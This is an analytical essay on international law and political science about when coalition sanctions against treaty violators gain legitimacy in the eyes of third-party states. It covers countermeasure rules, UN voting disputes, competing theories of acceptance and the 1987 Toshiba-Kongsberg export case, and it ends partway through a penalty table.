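# When sanctions by a coalition against a treaty violator are seen as legitimate

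## What coalition sanctions are and how their legitimacy can be observed

Coalition sanctions are penalties that a group of states jointly imposes on a state, a company or a person for breaking an international agreement. They range from an end to aid or a ban on flights to a full trade embargo. The group is the sanctioning coalition, and the party it punishes is the target. Most of the world usually belongs to neither side, and these third parties strongly affect whether the penalty hurts the target. They can join the sanctions, stay out, or sell the target what the coalition no longer sells. Their choice depends partly on what they stand to gain and partly on perceived legitimacy, which is an audience's belief that the coalition has the right to impose the penalty, whether or not the audience gains by it. The subject developed around arms control and now also applies to proposed international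 agreements on artificial intelligence.

The classic statement of the problem is Fred Iklé's article "After Detection, What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Iklé was an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Negotiators were then focused on the technical problem of detecting secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that detecting a violation achieves nothing unless somebody is able and willing to respond to it. His 1960 RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already made the underlying argument that a government has no reason to fear inspectors if it expects to come out ahead even after being discovered.

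Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious treaty violators than on adventurous ones. He doubted that the injured side would keep sanctions up once other policies looked more promising, and he did not expect world opinion to sustain the pressure, because people forget quickly. He also thought it would not be enough to restore the military balance that existed before the treaty, since a violator who risked only that would lose little by trying. Enforcement therefore needed states ready to accept real losses, and evidence that the public found authoritative and impartial.

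Forty years later, Roberts thought the evidence had become a weak point. The Reagan administration had failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and could not persuade critics that the plant had anything to do with weapons. But Roberts also remarked that other governments must find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in penalties. The self-interest charge is that a coalition punishes for its own commercial or strategic gain and uses the breach as a pretext, but third parties' doubts about the evidence can also serve their own interests.

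### Three legal routes to a penalty

Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order all member states to break off trade, transport and diplomatic relations with a target. Authorisation means approval of the penalties by a body entitled to give it, and such an order is its strongest form. It binds third parties as well as the states that asked for it. The drawback is that any of the five permanent members can veto a measure against itself or an ally.

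Retorsion, which needs no authorisation, means acts that are unfriendly but break no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid or limiting diplomatic contact. An embargo can also qualify if no trade treaty promises the target access. Such acts are lawful whatever their motive, so accusing a coalition of self-interest has political force but does not make its retorsion unlawful.

A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if it were not a response to an earlier breach by the target. For example, a state might close an airport to a foreign airline whose landing rights are guaranteed by treaty. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the UN's body of legal experts, sets out the rules for countermeasures. The General Assembly took note of the articles in December of that year. Courts and governments treat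 much of them as a statement of customary law, though they are not a treaty.

Under Article 42, a state counts as injured if the violator owed the obligation to it individually, or if the obligation was collective and the breach affected that state in particular. A breach can also injure all the other parties to a treaty when each party's restraint depends on everyone else's. Disarmament treaties are the standard example. Article 48 also allows states that were not injured to invoke the violator's responsibility. Any member of a group of states may do so when the obligation protects the group's collective interest (an obligation *erga omnes partes*), and any state may do so when the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole (an obligation *erga omnes*), as with the ban on aggression. These states may demand that the violator stop and make amends, but Article 48 does not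 mention countermeasures.

Injured states may go further, within limits:

- Article 49: a countermeasure may be directed only at the responsible state, and only to bring it back into compliance. Punishment is not a permitted purpose. The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- Article 50: it may not involve force, or violate fundamental human rights, other peremptory norms or the inviolability of diplomats.
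- Article 51: it must be proportionate.
- Article 52: the injured state must first call on the violator to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may freeze assets at once if the violator could otherwise move them. It must suspend the measure once the breach has stopped and a court with binding powers has the case.
- Article 53: it must end the measure as soon as the violator has complied.

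The International Law Commission's (2001) commentary explains that the rules on countermeasures are strict because countermeasures are open to abuse, and inequality between states makes the abuse worse. A state that acts on its own reading of the facts takes the risk that no breach occurred, in which case it may itself be in the wrong. The target's breach also does not excuse breaking obligations to other states, so a coalition member that breaks a promise to a neutral country while punishing the target is still responsible to that country.

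These rules apply to injured states, but many members of a sanctioning coalition are not injured by the breach. If their measures go beyond retorsion, they are third-party countermeasures, meaning countermeasures by states that the breach did not itself injure. Article 54 provides only that the chapter does not prejudice the right of Article 48 states to take "lawful measures" against the violator. The commission chose that phrase to leave open whether such measures include countermeasures. It had reviewed state practice and found little of it. The United States and other Western countries suspended the landing rights of the Polish and Soviet airlines after Poland imposed martial law in 1981, and the United States did the same to South African Airways under a 1986 act. But few states took part in such actions. Some acted at the request of the state that had suffered the breach, and others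 gave a different legal justification. In 1982, for example, the Netherlands stopped aid it had promised Suriname by treaty and cited a fundamental change of circumstances.

Article 54 therefore permits lawful measures without settling which measures are lawful, and a quarter of a century later that question is still open. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) finds insufficient evidence that states injured only indirectly by a breach have a right to take countermeasures, but notes that support for such a right has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Third-Party Countermeasures*, a 2025 article, defends the commission's caution and treats the dispute over Russian state assets as a sign of how unsettled practice remains. The EU considered confiscating Russian central bank money to compensate Ukraine, which would arguably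 have breached state immunity, and chose a different course. Lim and Mitchell, in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations*, read the existing norms more permissively and argue that they do not rule out coalitions taking collective countermeasures without UN approval.

Governments in the same alliances also disagree about countermeasures by uninjured states. In 2019 Estonia's president endorsed them against cyber operations, and a few months later the French armed forces ministry rejected them. In June 2022, with heavy sanctions on Russia already in place, EU governments were still asking the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, how the concept had evolved. It replied with *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022). The disagreement may matter less for arms control than it seems, because parties to a disarmament treaty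 can often claim injury under Article 42, though states outside the treaty cannot.

### The dispute over "unilateral coercive measures"

Most developing states object to sanctions that the UN has not authorised. They call these "unilateral coercive measures" even when many governments act together, because the UN has not approved them. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, the Assembly voted 127 to 14, with 38 abstentions, for a resolution against such economic measures in late 2025. Iraq had tabled it for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries.

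The arguments are clearer in an earlier debate, in June 2025, when the Assembly voted by 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to make 4 December a day against unilateral coercive measures. The United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* summarises the speeches. China's delegate objected that such measures place one country's domestic law above international law and bypass the Security Council. Malaysia, speaking for the South-East Asian states, complained of exclusion from the decision, and Gabon, speaking for the African Group, complained of the harm to development. Eritrea made the charge of self-interest directly, calling the measures tools of compulsion and saying that the motives behind those on Eritrea were too plain to need explaining.

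The EU's representative pointed to the consequences of doing nothing when a state gravely violates the Charter, which is a serious answer, especially where a veto has blocked action under Article 41. Canada's delegate observed that several supporters of the text impose sanctions of their own, which makes them look inconsistent but doesn't refute their argument. Britain's delegate said that British sanctions apply only to British persons and to dealings with the British economy. This is in effect a defence of retorsion, and it works for a plain refusal to trade. It is much weaker for secondary sanctions, the penalties some governments place on outsiders who deal with the target, which are a large part of the grievance. In October 2026, China and 27 other countries called for an end to all unilateral coercive measures. *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (Xinhua,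 2026) reports that their joint statement named secondary sanctions in particular and asked other states to help the targets. Twenty-eight is far fewer than 127, so many governments seem to object in principle without wanting to campaign on the issue.

### Lawful, justified, accepted

People often confuse three judgements about a penalty. A penalty is lawful if it follows the rules above, justified if sound moral reasons support it, and perceived as legitimate if an audience accepts the coalition's right to impose it. Any of these can be true without the others.

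The US embargo on Cuba, a one-country measure, is arguably lawful at its core and not much else. A refusal to trade can be retorsion. Yet in 2024 the General Assembly called for an end to the embargo by 187 votes to 2, as Mishra (2025) notes in *Amid shifting alliances, General Assembly demands end to US embargo on Cuba*, and human-rights advocates and UN experts have criticised the tightening sanctions as collective punishment. (Cuba disputes the legality as well, above all that of the Helms-Burton Act of 1996.)

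The 1998 flight ban on Yugoslavia had a strong moral case but a weak legal one. European governments imposed it over the humanitarian crisis in Kosovo. Britain's aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice, which the government first planned to give because of doubts about the ban's legitimacy. It then stopped the flights immediately, declaring that President Milosevic had forfeited the notice period "on moral and political grounds". The International Law Commission counts the ban as a breach of the aviation agreements. Yugoslavia called the ban unlawful and discriminatory.

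Third parties can also accept a measure that is neither lawful nor justified. Suppose a coalition acts on faulty intelligence and suspends a treaty with a state that has committed no violation, and third parties believe the intelligence. They will see the suspension as fully legitimate until the error comes out.

### When the violator is a company

Treaties bind states, so a company that does what its government promised to prevent does not, strictly speaking, breach the treaty. The government has to turn its promise into domestic law, then license, inspect and prosecute companies. Under the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, even when they exceed their authority, and of firms that exercise governmental powers. It is not normally responsible for the conduct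 of a private firm acting for profit unless it directed the firm, but it is responsible for failing to control the firm if the treaty required it to do so.

Countermeasures may be directed only at the responsible state. If a firm goes bankrupt as a by-product, the commission accepts that as unavoidable in its commentary. But a coalition that wants to penalise the firm itself will mostly rely on retorsion, by closing its own markets or refusing licences. Roberts observed in 2001 that some banned activities might take place in private plants, and that governments had learned to tailor sanctions to companies in illicit weapons work. A third party then has to judge both whether the firm carried out the banned activity and whether its government knew or failed to look. It is also easier to accuse the coalition of self-interest, because a penalised foreign firm often competes with firms in the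 coalition.

### The signs, and how far to trust them

Beliefs about legitimacy can't be observed directly. Votes are the easiest substitute to count, but they can be badly misleading, as those on the US embargo of Cuba show. Support for the yearly UN resolution against the embargo fell from 187 in 2024 to 165 in 2025 and 130 in 2026, while votes against rose from 2 to 7 to 17. AP's *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out* attributes the latest drop to a campaign by Washington, and Bloomberg's *US Wins Over 23 More Countries in UN Vote Against Cuba Embargo* reports that several Latin American governments allied with President Trump voted against the resolution. Meanwhile, the embargo had grown harsher. In January Trump had threatened tariffs on any country that supplied Cuba with oil. It seems unlikely that dozens of governments came to see the embargo as more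 legitimate as it tightened. Some governments voted on other grounds. In 2025 Poland explained its abstention by citing Cuba's support for Russia's war, and complained that the Charter was being applied selectively.

Joining sanctions costs a state more than voting to condemn a violation, and sometimes far fewer states do it. On 2 March 2022 the General Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, but only a few dozen states, most of them Western, imposed sanctions. Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey voted for the resolution but did not join the sanctions. Lim and Mitchell find this pattern common among developing and non-Western states, many of which condemned the military action and declared themselves non-aligned in what they called economic warfare. The vote does not show why these governments stayed out. They may have accepted that Russia had broken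 the law but denied that the coalition had the right to punish it, or they may have accepted both but been unable to afford the loss of trade.

Support fell even for condemnation. In February 2026, a UN General Assembly resolution that called for a ceasefire and reaffirmed Ukraine's borders received 107 votes in favor, with 12 against and 51 abstentions, according to LB.ua's *Генасамблея ООН ухвалила резолюцію "Підтримка тривалого миру в Україні"* (2026). This count is not strictly comparable with earlier ones because the texts of the resolutions differ.

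A state may also stay out of a sanctions coalition because it is indifferent. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's, because the violations did not threaten them. Joining is no clearer a sign that a government sees the sanctions as legitimate, since it may join to please an ally.

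Once sanctions are in force, neither compliance nor evasion reliably shows whether they are seen as legitimate. A bank may refuse the target's business because it fears secondary sanctions, even if it thinks the penalty is outrageous. A smuggler may operate from a country whose government fully accepts the penalty but has a poor customs service. Successful evasion also leaves no record, and secret trade with the target suggests a desire for profit more than a principled objection. Compliance and defiance are the strongest evidence when a state acts against its own interest, either by giving up valuable trade without being threatened or by openly defying a penalty, even though this harms it, and giving its reasons.

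Opinion surveys measure belief in a sanction's legitimacy most directly, because researchers can ask people what they believe. But answering requires no sacrifice, answers can shift with the wording, and most respondents know little about the treaty. Under authoritarian governments, they may not answer freely. Governments, rather than the public, also decide whether to join a sanction. Iklé's remark about short memories applies too, since a poll taken in the month of the breach is weak evidence of what the same public will tolerate three years later.

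## Five explanations of why outsiders accept or reject sanctions

After 2022 China and India kept importing Russian oil, which had become cheap. Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, describes them as third parties taking advantage of low prices and weak competition, and that may fully explain their purchases. But the purchases would look the same if the two governments thought that only the Security Council may order an embargo, or suspected the coalition of using the war to weaken a rival. They would also look the same if the governments saw no bargain among the great powers that they ought to respect, or resented penalties for this invasion when earlier ones had gone unpunished. Scholars have built a theory around each of these five motives. A single abstention or cargo of oil can't show which motive is at work, but a change in circumstances can, because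 the theories differ over what would change an outsider's mind.

### The right procedure

The oldest explanation comes from the political scientist Inis Claude, whose *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966) described the UN as "a dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of states' claims and actions. He called this function collective legitimisation. An outsider who thinks this way accepts a penalty because the proper body adopted it in the proper way, whether or not the outsider trusts the coalition that asked for it.

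In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the international lawyer Thomas Franck named four properties that make states more likely to obey a rule that nobody can force on them. The rule should be determinate, so that everyone can tell what it forbids. It should have symbolic validation, meaning the rituals and pedigree that mark it as authoritative. It should be coherent, treating like cases alike, and it should show adherence, which means that its makers followed higher rules about how to make rules. Sanctions meet these criteria well when a treaty defines the breach and names the body that decides on penalties, and badly when a coalition invents the penalty after the event.

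Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (International Organization, 1999) adds an explanation based on authority. A state may obey because it fears punishment, because obeying serves its interests, or because it believes it ought to. An institution has authority when enough states obey for the last reason, and a coalition that obtains the institution's approval gains some of that authority. Most governments that vote against "unilateral coercive measures" at the General Assembly make a similar argument, objecting to who made the decision.

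In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson doubts that the Security Council has this kind of authority. The Council is neither transparent nor accountable, and it decides similar cases differently on vague legal grounds. If the Council's authority came from shared norms, he argues, a close-knit regional organisation should confer more legitimacy than a worldwide body whose members have few values in common, but in practice the Council's approval counts for more. Thompson also went through 325 pages of Council speeches from the 1990 Iraq crisis and found only one speaker, the Soviet delegate, who approvingly called the Council or its resolutions legitimate. This count is weak evidence, because delegates kept invoking the will of the international community, which is surely a claim about who has the right to decide.

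If outsiders judge sanctions by procedure, they should accept sanctions authorised by a vote and reject the same sanctions without one, even when their trade and their suspicions of the coalition are the same in both cases. They should also keep accepting validly authorised sanctions until the body that issued them repeals them, however bad the coalition's motives come to look.

### What approval tells an outsider

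Thompson argues instead that authorisation works by informing foreign leaders and publics. A powerful state rarely needs an international organisation's help to coerce a weak one, and asking for approval slows and constrains it. It has to present aims it can defend, bargain over the details, wait, and let the other members watch what it does afterwards. A state that meant to exploit the crisis would be less willing to accept this, so a request for approval reassures foreign leaders. Foreign publics learn from the organisation's answer. Most people do not study distant disputes, so they rely on the verdict of a varied group of governments to judge whether the policy makes sense.

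Outsiders can learn from the verdict because the members want different things and no single state controls them. An ad hoc coalition consists of states that already agree with its leader, so on Thompson's account outsiders learn very little from its support, even if the coalition is large. Wei finds that states are less willing to form sanctioning coalitions with partners whose foreign policy preferences differ from their own. Outsiders therefore learn least from the support of the coalitions that are easiest to assemble.

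*International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy* (Chapman 2007) presents a formal model of how audiences respond to such decisions. Chapman's later book, *Securing Approval*, looks at refusal as well as approval, and argues that a refusal can warn the public that an action will be very costly or too aggressive.

In a hypothetical example, an outsider thinks a coalition is equally likely to be enforcing the rule or exploiting the breach. A body with independent members approves 80% of enforcers and 30% of exploiters. Out of 100 coalitions, half of each kind, it approves 40 enforcers and 15 exploiters. Since 40 of the 55 approved coalitions are enforcers, approval should raise the outsider's confidence that a coalition is enforcing the rule from 50% to 73%. Only 10 of the 45 coalitions that fail to win approval are enforcers, so refusal should lower it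 to 22%. A body that always follows the coalition's leader approves all 100, so its approval should leave the outsider's confidence at 50%.

The answer depends on where the outsider starts and how strict the body is. The figures in this table are invented too.

| Body and outsider | Confidence before | After approval | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent body (approves 80% of enforcers, 30% of exploiters) | 50% | 73% | 22% |
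| Same body, distrustful outsider | 20% | 40% | 7% |
| Body with an easy veto (approves 40% of enforcers, 5% of exploiters) | 50% | 89% | 39% |
| Body that always follows the leader | 50% | 50% | never refuses |

The distrustful outsider still thinks the coalition is probably exploiting the breach, even after a vote approves the sanctions. So a vote can satisfy the coalition's friends without persuading the governments that most need persuading. Where one member can easily block a decision, approval is stronger evidence that the coalition is honest. Refusal is weaker evidence that it is dishonest, because honest coalitions often fail there too. The Security Council is closer to this case. If a permanent member vetoes a penalty on its own ally, outsiders learn little about the coalition from the veto, since it mostly reflects that member's own interests.

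Refusal may also need support from domestic politics to restrain anyone. *Institutional Opposition, Regime Accountability, and International Conflict* examines territorial disputes from 1946 to 1995 and finds that an international organisation's opposition and a government's accountability at home reduced escalation together, but neither did so alone.

NATO is a problem for the information account. Its members are like-minded and it has a reputation for siding with the United States, so outsiders should learn little from its approval. Yet Chu (2025) points out in *Social Cues* that much of the world regarded NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as both illegal and legitimate. Chu theorizes that people take cues from institutions that represent a group they belong to. Citizens of liberal democracies look to NATO, while the Egyptians he surveyed responded more to the Arab League. If he is right,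 no single institution can reassure everyone, and a coalition needs to find out whose approval each audience cares about.

The people who know most about foreign policy should need the Council's opinion least, but Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020), in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, found that its approval raised support for military action by 15 points among American foreign policy elites and by 6 among the public. The published solution to Chapman's 2007 model contained errors, and the corrected version gives little support to the model's predictions about which institutions sway the public. The simple updating in the table doesn't depend on that model, but the claim that real audiences update this way needs better evidence.

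Nearly all of this work is about war. Thompson says his argument should also apply to economic coercion, but he tests it on military force, where outsiders have more to fear from a coalition with hidden aims. Applied to sanctions, the information account predicts that an unexpected vote from a friend of the target will persuade outsiders more than any number of votes from the coalition leader's allies. It also predicts that acceptance will fall when outsiders learn the coalition is profiting from the penalty, even if the authorising resolution is still in force, whereas the procedural account predicts no fall in that case.

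### An agreement among the powers

In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, Voeten (2005) argues that governments and citizens generally want political reassurance about the consequences of using force, rather than an independent verdict. The Security Council can give this reassurance because its decisions record a bargain among the major powers about how far any of them, especially the United States, may go. Approval means the other powers accept the action and will not resist it. If the United States acts without approval, other governments can take this as a shared sign that it has overstepped a limit, and they can coordinate their resistance.

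Voeten's account doesn't require anyone to be impartial. Suppose China votes for a penalty in return for a trade concession. By Thompson's logic, an outsider should discount the vote, because it reflects the concession and not China's opinion of the coalition's motives. On Voeten's account, the concession hardly matters as long as China means to keep the bargain, because a small state that trades with both Washington and Beijing can then join the sanctions without angering either.

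Kosovo is a difficulty for this explanation too, because no such bargain existed in 1999. Chu notes that even several non-Western members of the Council refrained from condemning the intervention. Economic sanctions are also less likely than bombing to cause a clash between great powers, so the reassurance is presumably worth less. And a deal among the strongest states may do little for governments that object to being excluded from it, as Malaysia did in the General Assembly in 2025.

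If this explanation is right, outsiders should begin to withdraw their support for the sanctions once one of the powers publicly abandons the bargain, even though the resolution still binds them. They should withdraw it faster if the coalition goes further than the other powers agreed, for instance by changing its demand from disarmament to a new government.

### Fair treatment

An outsider might reasonably care less about who voted on the sanctions than about whom they hurt and whether the coalition would impose them on a friendly country for the same violation.

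The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane set out the best-known standards for judging global institutions in their 2006 article *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. Under these standards, an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all by violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and it must act in line with its own stated procedures and goals. Their 2011 article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, examined the Security Council's decisions on military force.

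When a state breaks a treaty, these standards imply that the harm from a penalty should be proportionate to the breach and fall mainly on those responsible. They also rule out selective enforcement, since a coalition that excuses its friends is not pursuing its stated goal of upholding a rule. Outsiders can therefore assess the self-interest charge by comparing how a government treats similar cases, even though they can't see its motives.

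Outsiders can also look at what the coalition exempts. Wei recalls that the first rounds of sanctions on Russia in 2022 exempted Russian diamonds bound for Belgium, uranium for France and luxury goods from Italy. To an outsider under pressure to give up cheap oil, the coalition seems to apply its principle only where its own trade is not affected. However, the exemptions may have been needed to get every member to agree, and a coalition avoiding all losses would have exempted energy as well.

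Buchanan and Keohane were writing about when an institution deserves support, not when it gets support. People tend to judge fairness with their own side in mind, and the target's friends are the quickest to complain about double standards. If outsiders insisted on consistency, the approval of a body as inconsistent as the Council Thompson describes should hardly matter to them. However, they may accept an uneven enforcer when the realistic alternative is no enforcement.

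If fairness drives acceptance, support should fall as civilian suffering grows or similar violators go unpunished, even if the votes, the evidence and the outsiders' trade stay the same. Support should recover when the coalition limits the penalty to the people responsible.

### Trade, alliances and excuses

A sceptic would argue that outsiders accept or reject sanctions based on their trade and alliances, not on legitimacy, and appeal to principle when they need to justify their choice.

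Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) covers about sixty years of American sanctions and makes a good case for taking self-interest seriously as an explanation. Early found that other governments repeatedly undercut the sanctions by expanding trade with the target or giving it aid. The closest allies of the United States were often among those that did so most. Doubts about America's right to act do not easily explain this. Allies tend to have large commercial networks and less reason to fear American retaliation.

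The American grain embargo on the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan shows how interest can weaken support for sanctions within a few months, even though, as far as one can tell, nobody's opinion of the invasion had changed. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) describes how Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, none of which endorsed the invasion, pledged within eight days not to exploit the embargo. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. In April 1980 it signed a five-year grain deal. Australia and then Canada increased their own sales, Soviet grain imports reached a record 31 million tonnes that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

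Coalition members have interests of their own, which need not be commercial. Walentek's *Instrumental or Symbolic?* reviews evidence that American presidents gained approval at home by imposing sanctions between 1948 and 1999, regardless of what the sanctions achieved abroad. A government might sincerely enforce a rule and also gain approval for doing so, so the worked example simplifies real motives by treating a government as either an "enforcer" or an "exploiter".

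But even if legitimacy is only an excuse, a government gains nothing by citing a principle unless some audience takes it seriously. Authorisation also sometimes seems to change what a government is able to do. Drezner reports that in 1993 and 1994 Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea without UN backing, partly because Japanese parties had embarrassing financial links to an association of Koreans in Japan. UN approval seemed likely to outweigh the domestic political harm. Beliefs about motives matter even to the people sanctions hurt. Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, cites evidence that citizens of a sanctioned state are less willing to give in when they suspect the coalition of "ulterior motives".

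If the interest explanation is right, a government adapts its principles to suit its trade. It will accept sanctions on a rival that it would call illegitimate if the target were a customer, and it will object less when the coalition offers compensation or threatens secondary sanctions. New votes, better evidence and milder penalties will make no difference unless they change what the government stands to gain or lose. The historical record probably understates how often sanctions conflict with outsiders' interests. Wei argues that states are less likely to impose sanctions when they expect a third party to undermine them for geopolitical reasons, so many of the hardest cases never occur.

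### Punishing the violator or helping it comply

The discussion so far assumes that a breach calls for punishment. *The New Sovereignty* (1995), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, argues that it usually doesn't, because most states mean to keep their treaties. A state that falls short may have read a vague text differently, may lack the money, officials or control over its territory to do what it promised, or may need more time. Penalties fix none of these problems, so the Chayeses preferred reporting, technical aid, dispute settlement and persistent persuasion, an approach now known as managed compliance. When sanctions did go ahead, the Chayeses wanted broad support, which they described, in a passage Drezner quotes, as a safeguard against "the imposition of the will of the stronger".

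In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states mostly comply and that treaties seldom lead to sanctions. But they replied that most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. Thompson summarises their view as the claim that states comply only when they don't have to change their behaviour much. We therefore can't infer from high compliance with undemanding treaties how well states would comply with demanding ones. The more a treaty requires, the more its members usually gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to cancel that gain. Iklé had made much the same point about arms control in his 1961 article.

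The two sides partly have different kinds of breach in mind. A government that hides a weapons programme from inspectors understands the rule and can obey it without technical aid, while one that misses a deadline for destroying old stocks may well need money and engineers. Outsiders have to decide which kind of breach has occurred, often on poor evidence, and the target has an incentive to claim confusion or incapacity. That claim is easier to believe if the coalition skipped questions, warnings and offers of help. So even an outsider who agrees with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom about deterrence might want to see the Chayeses' remedies tried first.

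### Whether larger coalitions work better

The evidence is mixed on whether sanctions work better when a large coalition imposes them, though advocates of sanctions often treat a large coalition as both more effective and more legitimate. The reasons the evidence is mixed affect what outsiders should conclude from a coalition's size.

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) treats joint sanctions as a problem of collective action. Each state would like the others to bear the cost while it goes on trading with the target. Walentek sets out a standard version of the problem with two states. Sanctioning costs a state *c*, and it gets a benefit *b* when its partner sanctions, where *b* is larger than *c*. If both impose sanctions, each ends up with *b* − *c*. But a state that cheats while its partner sanctions gets the whole of *b*, and its partner is left with −*c*. If they meet only once,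 both cheat. If they meet again with probability *w*, cooperation can last provided that

*w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If the cost were 3 and the benefit 4, to use invented numbers, the chance of another encounter would have to be at least 75%. International organisations help because they bring the same states together repeatedly. Walentek reports that Martin studied 99 cases and found that organisations played a crucial part in holding sanctions together. She also found more cooperation where the sanctions were costlier.

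Drezner asked whether cooperation makes sanctions more effective. He used a dataset of sanctions from 1914 to 1990, with 110 episodes in his main tests. The leading state got no cooperation in more than half of them and significant cooperation in only ten. Those ten coalitions accounted for 56% of the target's trade on average, against 18% where the leader acted alone, so they could do far more economic harm. Yet without the backing of an international organisation, greater cooperation was associated with smaller concessions from the target. Drezner concluded that "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one". A target facing a loose coalition can wait for it to fall apart, as the grain embargo did.

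Large coalitions seem to have failed more often because governments openly changed their minds. He found no significant link between cooperation and territorial disputes or hostile relations, which is evidence against the explanation that large coalitions failed more often simply because leaders recruited partners only for the hardest disputes. The target's losses also rose as more states joined, so smuggling wasn't the main problem.

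An organisation's support reversed the result, though perhaps only slightly. In Drezner's model of concession size, the coefficient on cooperation is −0.59 without such support, and support adds 0.92, bringing it to +0.32. He explains that organisations can pay wavering members, reassure each state that the others are holding firm, and give leaders an answer to domestic critics. This explanation has little to do with persuading outsiders, and only the answer to critics depends on anyone's belief that the sanctions are legitimate.

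Anne Miers and Clifton Morgan (2002) focused on the number of demands. If a coalition makes one demand, its members can agree on what counts as success, and adding members increases the pressure. If it makes several, members rank them differently, and the target can offer a deal that satisfies only some members. Walentek summarises their prediction as follows: larger coalitions do better with a single demand, but with several demands they do better only if an organisation holds them together.

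Larger coalitions look more effective in later data than in Drezner's. Walentek reports that Navin Bapat and Morgan (2009), using a dataset of 888 threatened and imposed sanctions, found that multilateral sanctions worked better on average, especially on security issues. An update to 1,412 cases gave the same result. Bapat and Morgan's findings also fitted the argument about the number of demands, although few multilateral sanctions in the data involved several issues. Some of the disagreement may come from coding, because researchers have to judge what a coalition really wanted and whether it got it.

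A coalition has a reason to limit its demands to the treaty breach. Adding complaints about human rights or trade may attract new members, but it also gives members more to disagree about and makes the breach look more like a pretext.

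## Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, 1987: punishing companies for breaking export rules

In 1987 the governments involved agreed that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian one, had broken the West's export rules. They disagreed about who should punish the companies and whether a parent company that had not made the sale could be punished too.

### An embargo that relied on its members

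The rules came from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 and had 16 members by 1987, including Japan and most of NATO. It maintained secret lists of nuclear, military and dual-use industrial goods, and a member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item. According to the National Academies, the members agreed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to allow no more exceptions for the Soviet Union.

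CoCom was not based on a treaty. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement whose decisions were only recommendations. Each government licensed and prosecuted its own exporters, and CoCom had no penalties for a member that failed to do so. The United States had long overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressure would break up the arrangement. In 1976 an American firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington relented when it learned that such presses were available from France, but CoCom still refused the exception because the French had never admitted to selling any, and Cyril Bath lost the order.

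### The sale, the papers and the penalties

In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker 50.8% owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. Under contracts signed in 1981, Toshiba Machine supplied four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a ship's propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Trading, part of the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, supplied the computers that guided the machines, and the large trading house C. Itoh handled the export.

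CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once, and Toshiba Machine's had nine. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine got its licence by telling Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg got its licence after its representative told the Norwegian trade ministry that the controllers were for less sophisticated machinery. The equipment went to a Leningrad shipyard. Four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling equipment, followed under a 1983 contract. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that when Soviet officials came to Japan to inspect the goods, engineers showed them the simple functions during working hours and the real ones after the plant had emptied.

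Japanese officials credited the discovery of the violation to Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office and is said to have written to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had deduced it from a series of clues. MITI's first inquiry produced no results. Norwegian police began investigating in February 1987, Japan reopened its inquiry in April at American urging, and a Detroit newspaper broke the story on 27 April.

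Japan and Norway then acted within weeks. The United States added its own penalties about twenty months later, under an order that President Reagan signed in December 1988. The penalties ran for three years, and their terms are in the National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988).

| Company | Part in the sale | Consequences at home | American penalty from 28 December 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
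| Toshiba Machine | Made and sold the milling machines | One-year ban on trade with the Soviet bloc; fine of 2 million yen | Ban on imports and on government purchases |
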